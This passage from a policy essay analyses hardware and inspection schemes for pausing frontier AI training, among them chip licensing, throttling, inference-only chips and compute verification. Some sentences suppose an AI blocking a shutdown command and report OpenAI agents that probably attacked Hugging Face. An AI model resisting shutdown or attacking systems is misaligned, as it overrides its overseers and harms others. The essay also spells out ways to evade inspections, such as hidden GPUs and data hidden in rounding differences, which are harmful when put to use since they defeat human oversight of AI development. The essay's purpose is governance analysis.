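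If anyone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys inside. It could also be set to destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A remote command that destroyed chips would be unsuitable for a soft pause, which has to be reversible.

Firmware and security blocks only measure how much work a chip does. A guarantee processor could also examine what the work is, which would allow much narrower rules. For example, it could require a licence only for computations above a certain size, or report that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train without revealing the exact number. A government could then pause large training runs without stopping a hospital's software. One of the possible rules that Petrie and colleagues list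 would prevent anyone from ever forbidding certain workloads.

The owner of the chip or a group of states might set these rules. To keep every device up to date, the processor could block its AI chip unless the owner installed new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. The interval would be adjustable, and a soft pause would require a much shorter one.

Ansari points out that the guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but that the whole scheme depends on it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much sending all the AI chip's data through another processor would slow the chip. Reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, although early versions might have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

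CNAS suggests that moderate hardware security could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible, and that stronger protection in later chips would make inspections less important. Ansari similarly argues for hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. For a soft pause, this would mean accepting that a state could unlock some of its chips, as long as others found out in time to respond.

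### Slowing chips by degrees

Shutting a chip down completely is a drastic response to an uncertain danger. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) look for ways to slow a chip in steps, so that the response can match the strength of the evidence of danger. They restrict the chip's internal memory instead of its arithmetic circuits, because an AI chip cannot calculate while it waits for data.

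Ma and Forzani tested this in a detailed simulation of an Nvidia A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100, running language models. Inference has two phases: the chip first processes the user's prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. When they cut one of the chip's memory stores to an eighth of its size, prompt processing slowed by up to 80%, while writing the answer hardly slowed. When they made the same store respond eight times more slowly, writing slowed by 80% and prompt processing was almost unaffected. The controls would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits to the chip. After a change, the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles a second.

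If these cuts slowed training by the same 80%, a 150-day run would take 750 days. But the simulations covered only inference, and training may respond differently. An 80% cut would also fall short of the 90–99% that Buterin wants, although Ma and Forzani found that some combinations of controls slow the chip more than either control alone.

The circuits' designers were mainly thinking of an AI system that misbehaves on a chip whose owner wants to stop it. The circuits therefore trigger a slowdown when a signed command arrives, but the designers acknowledge that an AI or a hostile person might try to block the command. Engineers could avoid this weakness by using the same circuits in a licensing scheme, where the slowdown begins if permission does not arrive.

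A licensing scheme can also let chips keep running at a small fraction of their capacity when permission lapses. Ansari reports that Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described a scheme in which GPUs fall back to 1% of their normal performance.

### The same signature for every chip

In all of these designs, a regulator can decide which individual chips may run. Petrie notes that if inspectors found a company's chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them. The same power would let it cut off a political opponent or keep an army's data centre running while everyone else's was off.

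Under Buterin's proposal, each industrial AI chip would need three signatures a week to run, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would not be tied to a particular device, so the same three would work on every chip in the world, and the bodies could not permit some chips while blocking others.

This would be far simpler to run than per-chip licences, because the three bodies would publish one short message a week instead of billions of separate ones. Anybody could copy the message, and a data centre with no internet connection could receive it on a memory stick. Owners would not have to tell anyone how many chips they had or what they were using them for.

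The drawback is that nobody could use the signatures against smugglers, because stolen chips would accept them too. That removes one of the main commercial reasons for building the circuits. Petrie hopes chip companies will adopt licensing if it lets them sell to customers that export controls would otherwise rule out. But a government would be unlikely to relax those controls if it could shut off the exported chips only by shutting off its own country's chips too.

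Equal treatment would also depend on the signatories sharing their signatures with everyone. If all three signed in secret and gave the signatures only to a favoured army, only that army's chips would keep running. Buterin mentions an optional safeguard that seems to address this, in which the chip would also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a blockchain is a public ledger that is hard to alter. Any signatures that worked for one owner would then be available to all. Manufacturers could still make chips without the lock, so Buterin would add random inspections.

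### How a chip can tell that a signature is new

A signature does not expire by itself. If a chip accepted last week's message again this week, a pause would never begin. Engineers have three main ways to prevent this.

When messages carry serial numbers, the chip stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message without a higher one, as in the firmware design. This proves that the chip has not used the message before, but not that somebody signed it recently.

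**Random numbers.** The chip generates a number and accepts only a licence for that number, as the security blocks do. Nobody could have signed the licence before the number existed. Petrie uses numbers 128 bits long, of which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose the authorities issued two licences a day to each of 10,000 blocks on a million chips for five years. That would be about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matched any of the old ones would be roughly 10⁻²⁵. (Petrie also arrives at 36 trillion, although he writes 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give a tenth as many.)

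Each permission message is valid for a specified week, which the chip checks against the current date. The chip therefore needs a clock that its owner cannot change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for a guarantee processor that enforces time-based rules.

Random numbers give the strongest assurance, but each licence then works on only one chip or block, which would bring back the selective control that Buterin wants to avoid. His scheme would instead need serial numbers, a protected clock or both. Only the clock would reject an old message that a chip had never used. A pause with one signature for everybody would therefore depend on a protected clock, which Petrie's security blocks can do without.

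### When one body does not sign

Suppose the three bodies sign every Monday, and each set of signatures lets a chip run for a week. A developer is 60 days into a 150-day training run on 100,000 Rubin GPUs when the current permission expires. Two bodies have signed the next message, but the third has seen evidence of a dangerous AI system and withholds its signature. Every industrial chip in the world then slows to 1% of its normal speed, the fallback in RAND's scheme.

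The table shows the effect on this cluster if the chips reach half their permitted peak speed, as in the earlier estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the full run.

| | Full speed | 1% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of full-speed GPUs | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Time to finish the training run | 90 days | About 25 years |
| Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3 hours | About 13 days |
| Time to produce an answer that normally takes 5 seconds | 5 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

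After 26 weeks the third body signs again. By then the cluster has done less than two days' worth of normal work during the pause, and it needs another 88 days to finish. The run ends about 330 days after it began, 180 days late. As long as the developer has kept a copy of the partly trained model, it doesn't lose any of the completed training.

Even at 1%, the cluster would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in two weeks. The fallback would stop the largest runs but not all serious training. It would also protect essential services poorly, since a hospital that needs answers in seconds would wait minutes. Hospitals could keep working only if they had many more chips than they normally need or could manage with smaller models.

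The third body might also fail to sign because of a cyberattack, a strike or a dispute over its budget. Suppose each body had a 0.1% chance of missing any given week, independently of the others. When all three must sign, the chance of at least one accidental pause in a year is:

1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%

If any two of the three signatures were enough, an accidental pause would require two failures in the same week, and its yearly chance would fall to about 0.016%. The risk would be higher in practice, because a war or a widespread internet failure could affect several bodies at once. But no single body could start a pause, and a thief could defeat a pause by stealing only two keys. Choosing which bodies should hold the keys is a separate, political question.

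Longer permissions would also reduce accidental slowdowns. If each message lasted four weeks and the bodies still signed every week, they would have about three weeks to fix a problem before any chip slowed down. But a deliberate pause would then take up to four weeks to begin.

### What exists so far

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and there is no clear way yet to build a "speculative" one.

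| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licences that a chip checks cryptographically | Near-term if built on existing security features; requires R&D to withstand states |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
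| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Joint approval comes closest to Buterin's three signatures and has the lowest rating. Ansari found no prototype and several unanswered questions, including how to manage the keys and what to do when a signatory does not respond. Buterin's version would be simpler in one respect, because his signatories would approve all chips to run without having to examine individual training runs.

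Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms in general, and that it would take another 4 years until enough chips had them. If the companies had started in April 2026, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. That would be too late for the five-year emergency Buterin had in mind in January 2025.

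Firmware could close part of the gap. Petrie proposes to introduce the firmware version first and replace it with stronger hardware later, using the same licence files and approval process for both. His six-month estimate covers only the engineering. Governments would still have to get manufacturers to release the update and owners to install it. Owners of chips already in data centres would have little reason to install it voluntarily.

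Engineers have made more progress on checking where chips are. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill in the US Congress, reports working prototypes of location checks on H100s. The prototypes measure how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return, and use that time to estimate the chip's position to within about 50 miles. This shows that manufacturers can add some security functions to existing chips through software, but a location check cannot slow a chip down.

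### Back doors and stolen keys

The Chip Security Act is also at the centre of a dispute over whether outsiders should have any control over a customer's chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill would require high-performance chips to have security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks, before export. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch disables it from outside.

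CAIS Action Fund replies that it does not want these things either. The bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch", and a location check would leave the chip's performance unchanged. This defends the bill well, but it does not help the case for a soft pause, which cannot work without something very like a kill switch. Advocates of a soft pause would have to argue that a kill switch can be acceptable, an argument the bill's supporters have avoided.

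Critics compare the bill to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with keys that let law enforcement read private communications. Security experts warned that criminals could exploit the same access, and the government dropped the programme after a public backlash. CAIS Action Fund says location checks differ because they need no new hardware, cannot read the user's data, and would operate openly under companies' control.

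Only some of these replies also apply to chips that need permission to run. Most of the designs require new hardware, though the firmware version does not. Buterin's scheme is easier to defend on privacy than the location checks, because the chip would receive a public message and send nothing back. Per-chip licences would reveal at least which chips an owner was using. The guarantee processor would require the most trust, since it has access to everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues propose making its design fully open source, so that every country could check it for hidden functions, and having all the parties monitor its production.

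The comparison with the Clipper chip is strongest for keys. A thief who obtained the regulator's private key could produce any number of valid licences, and the pause would fail. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop and the soft pause would become permanent. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in different countries, storing keys in specialised secure hardware, and requiring several independent parties to sign. These measures can't rule out theft or loss, but an attacker would have to break into several well-protected institutions instead of one.

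He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all. Buterin's scheme could not easily adopt this protection. If each batch had its own key, the signatories could let one batch run and stop another, and anyone who knew which customers had bought which batch could again single them out. To treat everyone equally, the scheme would need all chips to accept the same keys, so a thief who stole those keys could unlock every chip at once. Replacing stolen keys would also be difficult, because Petrie's design builds the public key permanently into the circuitry so that no one can alter it. Chips already in use would keep accepting signatures made with the stolen keys until their owners replaced the chips.

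## Stopping training while AI services keep running

A pause that withholds signatures from every industrial chip would stop a hospital's AI software as well as training runs. It would also stop most of the industry's income, because AI companies earn money by running models. They spend much of that money on training new ones. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Under Buterin's scheme, most of that revenue would stop within a week of a missed signature.

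A pause on training alone would be far cheaper. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that companies could keep serving customers with current models, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected little effect on growth. Chip companies would probably suffer more. On the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%. An Anthropic employee had also just resigned with a warning about humanity's future, so general alarm may explain part of the fall. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT as they do today.

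Stopping training while AI services keep running is hard because the same chips do both. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, answering a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic to read the prompt, fast memory to write the reply, and links between chips when the model is too big for one. Training needs the same three things, and GPUs supply them all. A government that wants to stop only training must either control what people do with GPUs or replace them with chips that can do less.

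### Requiring companies to serve customers

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recounts that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing frontier AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published that August, gives four options for pacing it through domestic regulation. The simplest would require frontier companies to use all their compute for external inference, which means running existing models for customers. Any chips that customers didn't need would stand idle.

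Stopping training while AI services keep running needs no new hardware, and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, thinks the government could impose it almost immediately. With harsh enough penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce it. The group would still prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee, who could check that the compute a company reports as external inference is actually used for that.

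A developer could get around the rule by selling inference to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. It could also save its customers' conversations to train on later. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on anything saved from external use of their models. It says that even with these bans, companies could stockpile data before the rule took effect, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

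Requiring 100% external inference also leaves no compute for safety research. The group treats this rule as a stopgap and would move on to a mixed allocation, for example 70% for external inference, 25% for safety research and 5% for any use the company chooses. A developer with 100,000 Rubin GPUs would then have 5,000 for frontier training, and a run that takes 150 days on all 100,000 would take a little over eight years. This would cut training compute by 95%, which is within the 90–99% range Buterin proposed for all industrial computing.

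But companies could easily relabel ordinary research as safety research. To discourage this, the group would make them publish the results and nearly all the code, so any company that used its safety allocation to improve its products would also help its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise the share if the system worked.

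Like Buterin's single signature, the fixed percentages in these rules apply equally to every frontier company. The AI Futures Project points out that an official therefore can't easily use them against one that the government dislikes. Auditors would have some discretion over what counts as external inference, though much less than an official who issues licences chip by chip.

The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown by the United States alone would also slow China, whose developers learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. An inference-only rule would help Chinese companies in one way,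 because they could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up with them.

### How an inspector could recognise training

The lowest-tech check is human inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into frontier companies, with physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log the jobs on their clusters, so AI Frontiers expects inspectors' access to be fairly simple to arrange. Inspections could begin long before engineers perfect any verification technology. They would be less effective if a government helped a company cheat, since the two could keep a second set of records or a second data centre.

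Other checks examine the machines. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft superintelligence treaty, which covers chip use, lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power, heat and network traffic measurements, on-chip mechanisms, operator declarations, and reruns of the declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator has to switch the chips off if these methods can't give enough assurance. They consider a complete shutdown reliable even where every other check fails, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point.

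In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so the whole site's power draw and network traffic rise and fall together. During inference, they vary with customer demand, which is higher at some hours than others. Software can learn to classify workloads from these patterns, but an operator could disguise them, for instance by running pointless calculations to fill the gaps. A classifier that is accurate for honest operators might therefore do much worse on dishonest ones.

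**Links between chips.** Inspectors could also make training impractical by unplugging the fast cables between racks or fitting devices that limit how much data passes. Text takes up very little space. A rough estimate from Google's traffic in 2025 suggests that a rack of about 100 H100-class chips takes in some 20 kilobytes a second, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would leave text services mostly unharmed (video would be another matter). Training chips have to share updates to the model's weights, which are far larger. A 10-gigabyte update takes well under a tenth of a second over one Rubin GPU's link to the outside network. Under the limit it would take:

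10¹⁰ bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

Sending the updates for a run that needed 1,000 of them would take more than three years at this speed. But researchers can already compress updates about a hundredfold with little loss, which would cut the time to about 12 days. They can also train separate copies of a model for days at a time and merge them occasionally. Slow links alone would therefore not stop a determined developer.

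**Recomputing outputs.** The operator declares which model it is running. Devices on the cables record what goes in and out, and inspectors pick a random sample of requests, run them through the same model on their own machines, and compare the answers. If the answers match, the chips probably did what the operator declared. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest operator's answers don't always match exactly, and a dishonest operator could hide data in those differences. In prototypes, about 1% of the output could carry hidden data without raising suspicion.

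**Clearing memory.** A hidden training run has to keep its half-finished model somewhere. Inspectors could have the chips fill their memory with random-looking data generated from a number the inspectors choose, then demand randomly selected pieces of it at short notice. A chip that had kept something else in memory could not return the data in time. Afterwards the operator would reload the approved model. The check has to be extremely thorough, because a hidden 1-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of the 19,200 gigabytes in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each.

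### How strict the checks would have to be

These checks would have to defeat the best way of cheating, which probably uses reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to make many attempts before each update to its weights. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and hides 5,000 from inspectors. It could generate attempts on the 95,000 declared chips while pretending to serve customers, smuggle the best ones to the hidden chips, and update the model there. It would then have to get each new version of the model back to the declared chips.

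One can work out from this roughly how strict each check would have to be. Against today's training methods, any one of the following would probably slow the cheat a great deal:

| Check | Level needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for the chips' work or memory | More than 95% of it | The cheat gains little if the unexplained share is no larger than its hidden data centre |
| Clearing memory | Every few minutes | A 3-gigabyte part of a model takes over 8 hours to send at 100 kilobytes a second |
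| Recomputing outputs | Less than 0.01% of traffic can hide data | The cheat would have to discard 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts |

The last figure is very demanding because a developer would want to keep only the best attempts anyway, so losing 99% of them might do little harm. In published experiments, training begins to suffer when developers keep one attempt in 16, but nobody has published a method that works with one in 10,000. The prototypes that leave 1% of the output open to smuggling are a hundred times too lax.

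No prototype is publicly known to have reached any of the three levels, although engineers working on the problem have become more optimistic about recomputing outputs and accounting for memory. In an interview with Nautilus after early October 2026, the statistician William Fithian said the verification tools were still under development and that he expected them to take some time to become solid. The AI Frontiers proposal for human inspectors is attractive partly because these tools are not ready.

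Even checks that met these levels might work only for a time. They all depend on training currently needing much more communication than inference, and researchers could design training methods that need less. That might take people a year or more, but highly capable AI systems might do it faster, and a government would be most likely to want a pause when it feared such systems.

### The hardwired pause

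In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would build the distinction between training and inference into chips. Three of them, the Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen (an economist), Fithian, and Wesley Holliday (a philosopher), summarised the proposal as a sequence of steps in a Project Syndicate op-ed, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

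1. Governments halt the production of training-capable chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs.
2. Manufacturers produce inference-only chips, which run approved models fast but are impractical for training frontier models.
3. As these chips become plentiful, owners phase out their old training-capable ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.

The pause would last about ten years, though Eichengreen and colleagues think it could continue longer, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Holliday told Nautilus that the plan is a template governments could adapt, and that the researchers study only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. The plan doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. Holliday thought the United States could begin alone and that this might interest China in joining.

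The halt in chip production relies on a narrow supply chain, in which the researchers find bottlenecks besides TSMC and ASML. ASML's most advanced machines need mirrors from one German company, Zeiss, and shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that stopping chip production would be the most robust way to stop AI development because technical verification is more complicated and easier to defeat, according to openparliament.ca. He would go further than the Berkeley group by also ending maintenance of the factories.

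Existing chips are harder to deal with, because until enough inference-only chips exist, governments have to find the old ones, register them, and verify that nobody is training on them. A pause enforced through hardware would therefore start with all the verification problems described above. If inference-only chips took as long to become widespread as permission-checking chips are estimated to take, inspectors would have to police GPUs for five and a half to eight years of a ten-year pause. The transition might go faster, since some suitable chips already exist and manufacturers would have nothing else to sell to data centres.

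Fithian answers that the inspectors would not need to catch small violations. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A cheat who wanted to go significantly beyond Astra would have to disguise months of training on an enormous number of chips as other work. This is a good argument as long as frontier training needs that many chips, but better training methods would weaken it each year.

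### Why halting production matters

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives another reason for stopping production, which the op-ed does not mention. It models a pause between two rival countries as a repeated game in which either could secretly resume development. If both keep adding computing power while they comply, the capability gap between them stays the same, but a country that cheats needs less and less time to close it. In one example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Once it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

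The two countries will eventually find the monitoring too expensive. In the model, cooperation stays worthwhile only until about the 32nd month even if monitoring costs half as much, and is never worthwhile if it costs twice as much. The exact months mean little because the model assumes payoffs that nobody can measure. Still, the results suggest that a rule that only bans training would become harder to sustain if companies kept buying GPUs to serve customers, and that sustaining it for ten years would be very difficult. The hardwired pause would stop the stock of training-capable chips from growing and then shrink it.

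### What an inference-only chip would leave out

Holliday explains in general terms that an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training requires. The chip can't simply leave out multiplication, which makes up most of the work in both training and inference. But training also has to store intermediate results as data passes through the network and repeatedly rewrite the weights. A designer can restrict these steps without making inference much slower.

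The strictest design builds both the network's architecture and its weights into the circuits, so the chip can run only one approved model. Eichengreen and colleagues say that such chips already exist, but that companies have had little reason to buy them because developers replace frontier models so often. During a long pause, models would stay in use for longer, so this would no longer be a drawback.

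But if people found a serious flaw in the approved model, such as a reliable way to make it help with cyberattacks, nobody could correct the weights. Owners would have to add filters around the model, switch the chips off, or replace them.

*Exstill* (2026) describes a less rigid design for the small models that companies run alongside a frontier model. It fixes the architecture in silicon but lets the owner load new weights, so a new version of the same kind of model needs no new chip. During a pause, developers could correct a flawed model, but somebody could also load an unapproved one. To prevent that, the chip would need a further lock, perhaps one that accepts only weights signed by a regulator.

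Companies already sell hardware aimed at inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems and an inference deal worth over $10 billion for 750 megawatts of capacity. Manufacturers aim these products at inference because the hardware runs it cheaply, but that is a much lower standard than making training impractical for an owner with time and skilled engineers. Regulators would have to test each design by having people try to train on it.

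### Costs, preserves and monopolies

The economic case for the hardwired pause is that it would let countries keep the benefits of existing AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and the pause would eventually retire nearly all of them. Replacing them as they wore out or became uneconomic might add only a modest cost, but retiring them in the first year would waste most of what their owners had paid and leave too few chips to run AI services.

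Some useful research also requires training models, such as those for biology or weather. In their op-ed, published in English by Mint, the three professors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. The preserves would reduce the pause's effect on science, but they would also hold some of the last training-capable chips, so a government that seized a preserve would gain a large advantage.

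The op-ed acknowledges other weaknesses. Governments might lack the patience to cooperate for so long. Existing chips might undermine the pause unless somebody first took a sufficiently complete census of them. Inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. Companies that already own frontier models could become monopolists, because nobody would be allowed to train a competing model.

Building weights into the chips would make that last problem worse. A hospital that bought hardware with one company's model in it couldn't switch suppliers without buying new hardware. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson has already told the Los Angeles Times that he suspects Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation partly to prevent competition. The three professors say only that regulation must stop developers from exploiting their market power. Governments might have to cap prices or force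 developers to license their models to several chipmakers, and either would be a large intervention to maintain for ten years.

### Reinforcement learning on an inference-only chip

The two chip designs differ most in how well they stop reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted based on the results, usually every few minutes. A chip with loadable weights could take each new version of the model. A developer could therefore build a huge fleet of legal inference-only chips to make the attempts and use a much smaller number of hidden GPUs to adjust the weights, and the legal chips would never perform a training operation. A chip with fixed weights could not take part, because it would keep running the original model.

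Even with fixed weights, somebody could collect good answers from the approved model and use them to train another model elsewhere. The European Commission's guidelines generally count the computation used to generate such training data as training, but a chip can't detect whether its owner will use an answer once or keep it for training. The AI Futures Project's ban on training with such data applies to how the answers are used afterwards, and only auditors could enforce it.

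The cheat still has to adjust the weights somewhere, so inspectors can look for the hidden GPUs that do this. If they reduce the number of those GPUs far enough, even unlimited attempts will produce little progress. The hardwired pause depends on both the new chips and the census of old ones. A government that deployed the new chips without finding the hidden GPUs might only make reinforcement learning cheaper.

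Small experiments would be almost impossible to stop. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the improvements used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Inspectors cannot reliably find every cluster that small, so Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as chips.

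### Getting more out of a fixed model

People can also make an AI system more capable without changing its weights, by letting the model reason longer before it answers, having it make many attempts and keeping the best, or running many copies on different parts of a problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) already doubted whether large training runs were still the key chokepoint, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that inference was becoming central to progress.

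A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task, each attempt is independent, and somebody can check the result, as one can test whether a piece of software works. With two attempts, the chance of at least one success is 19%. With 20 attempts it is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If inference-only chips made each attempt ten times cheaper, the money that used to buy two attempts would buy 20. Attempts often fail for the same reason, which would reduce the benefit, and extra attempts don't help with a task the model can't do at all. But a hardwired pause would encourage industry to spend ten years making inference as cheap as possible, which would steadily increase what people could do with the approved models.

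Some of that work could be AI research. Scher's list of 28 verification mechanisms includes monitoring inference for banned research, which would mean reading what customers ask and what the models answer. The AI Futures Project suggests a simpler limit, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier for their research. Nine months into a pause, every model would be old enough, so the rule would suit a slowdown better than a stop.

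A training pause would also leave the dangers of existing models in place. The OpenAI agents that probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on inference, the running of trained models, so an order to stop training would not have interrupted them. If the warning sign is a finished system acting dangerously, only cutting inference would deal with it. Stopping training is the better tool when today's models are tolerable but people fear the next ones.

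### Which of these pauses are soft

The inference-only rule is easy to reverse, since a company could return its chips to training as soon as the government lifted the rule. Strictly, it is not a soft pause because, like OpenAI's own pauses, it restricts what people do with chips that remain at full power. But this distinction matters little in practice, and the rule achieves much of what a soft pause is for.

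Limits on links come closer to the definition because they physically reduce the compute that large training runs can use. Workers can reverse them by plugging the cables back in, and the chips are not damaged. Workers could also prepare the equipment in advance and leave it unused until danger rose, which fits Buterin's idea of a button quite well.

The hardwired pause becomes less reversible as it proceeds:

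| Measure | What people must do to resume training | Is it soft? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% external inference | Assign the chips to different work | Reversible, but restricts use rather than supply |
| Slow links between racks | Reconnect the fast network | Yes, for training |
| Halt in production of GPUs | Restart production, while existing GPUs can train at once | Only if factories stay ready |
| GPUs replaced and kept in storage | Reinstall them | Arguably, at first |
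| GPUs replaced and destroyed | Manufacture a new generation | No |

Holliday calls the hardwired pause "temporary but durable", and its durability would make it harder to reverse. If owners destroyed their GPUs and the danger turned out to be exaggerated, the world would need years to rebuild its training capacity. Storing the GPUs under international seal would let training resume sooner, although they would age. A government that broke the seals could also use them to restart the race that the pause was meant to end.

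## Finding and counting the chips

Chips built to need signed permission would stop wherever they were, even if nobody knew who had them. Somebody has to find any other chip and then update its firmware, unplug it or get the owner to do so. Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing power that a pause would reach in one of these ways.

A pause can cut world compute by no more than the share governments can reach. At 80% coverage, stopping every chip within reach would cut it by only 80%, short of the 90–99% that Buterin wants.

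### The world's stock of AI chips

The most detailed public figures on AI chip sales come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* works from their revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, so a Rubin GPU counts as almost nine H100s.

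The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. (Koopmanschap and Barten describe their figure of 20.2 million as a number of chips, but it is almost certainly in the same unit.) Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. The stock has grown a lot since then. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales for the whole of 2026 grow at that rate, they will add about 33 million H100-equivalents, for a total of roughly 53 million by the end of the year. This projection ignores chips that owners have retired.

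Almost all of these chips were made before any control hardware existed, since Ansari found no working prototype of an off-switch or guarantee processor in April 2026. At best, a firmware update might add licensing to some of them.

New chips could outnumber the old ones quickly. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip had controls. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock grows at about the same rate, and the old chips' share of it shrinks accordingly:

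coverage after n years ≈ 1 − 1/2.5ⁿ

Coverage would then be 60% after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. If sales instead stayed at their 2026 level, coverage would be about 65% after three years and would take more than 14 years to reach 90%. Old chips wearing out would shorten that time somewhat.

Even 94% coverage would leave a lot of hardware running. The remaining 6% is all the hardware that existed when the rule began, and governments would still have to find it. If the rule had begun at the end of 2026, that hardware would amount to 53 million H100-equivalents, or as much computing power as about 60 clusters of 100,000 Rubin GPUs each.

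### Who owns the chips and where they are

Most AI chips belong to a few very large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, nearly 80% of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A control scheme that only Nvidia adopted would not cover those TPUs.

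AI companies often rent the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10–15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A pause that stopped only these developers would therefore have left most of the world's AI compute running.

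According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and Chinese production data, 72% of the AI compute made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. So the United States can't reach 90% coverage by controlling only its own territory, and adding China would bring the total to about 82%. American companies own some of the remaining 18%, which might make that share easier to cover.

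### A registry from factory to disposal

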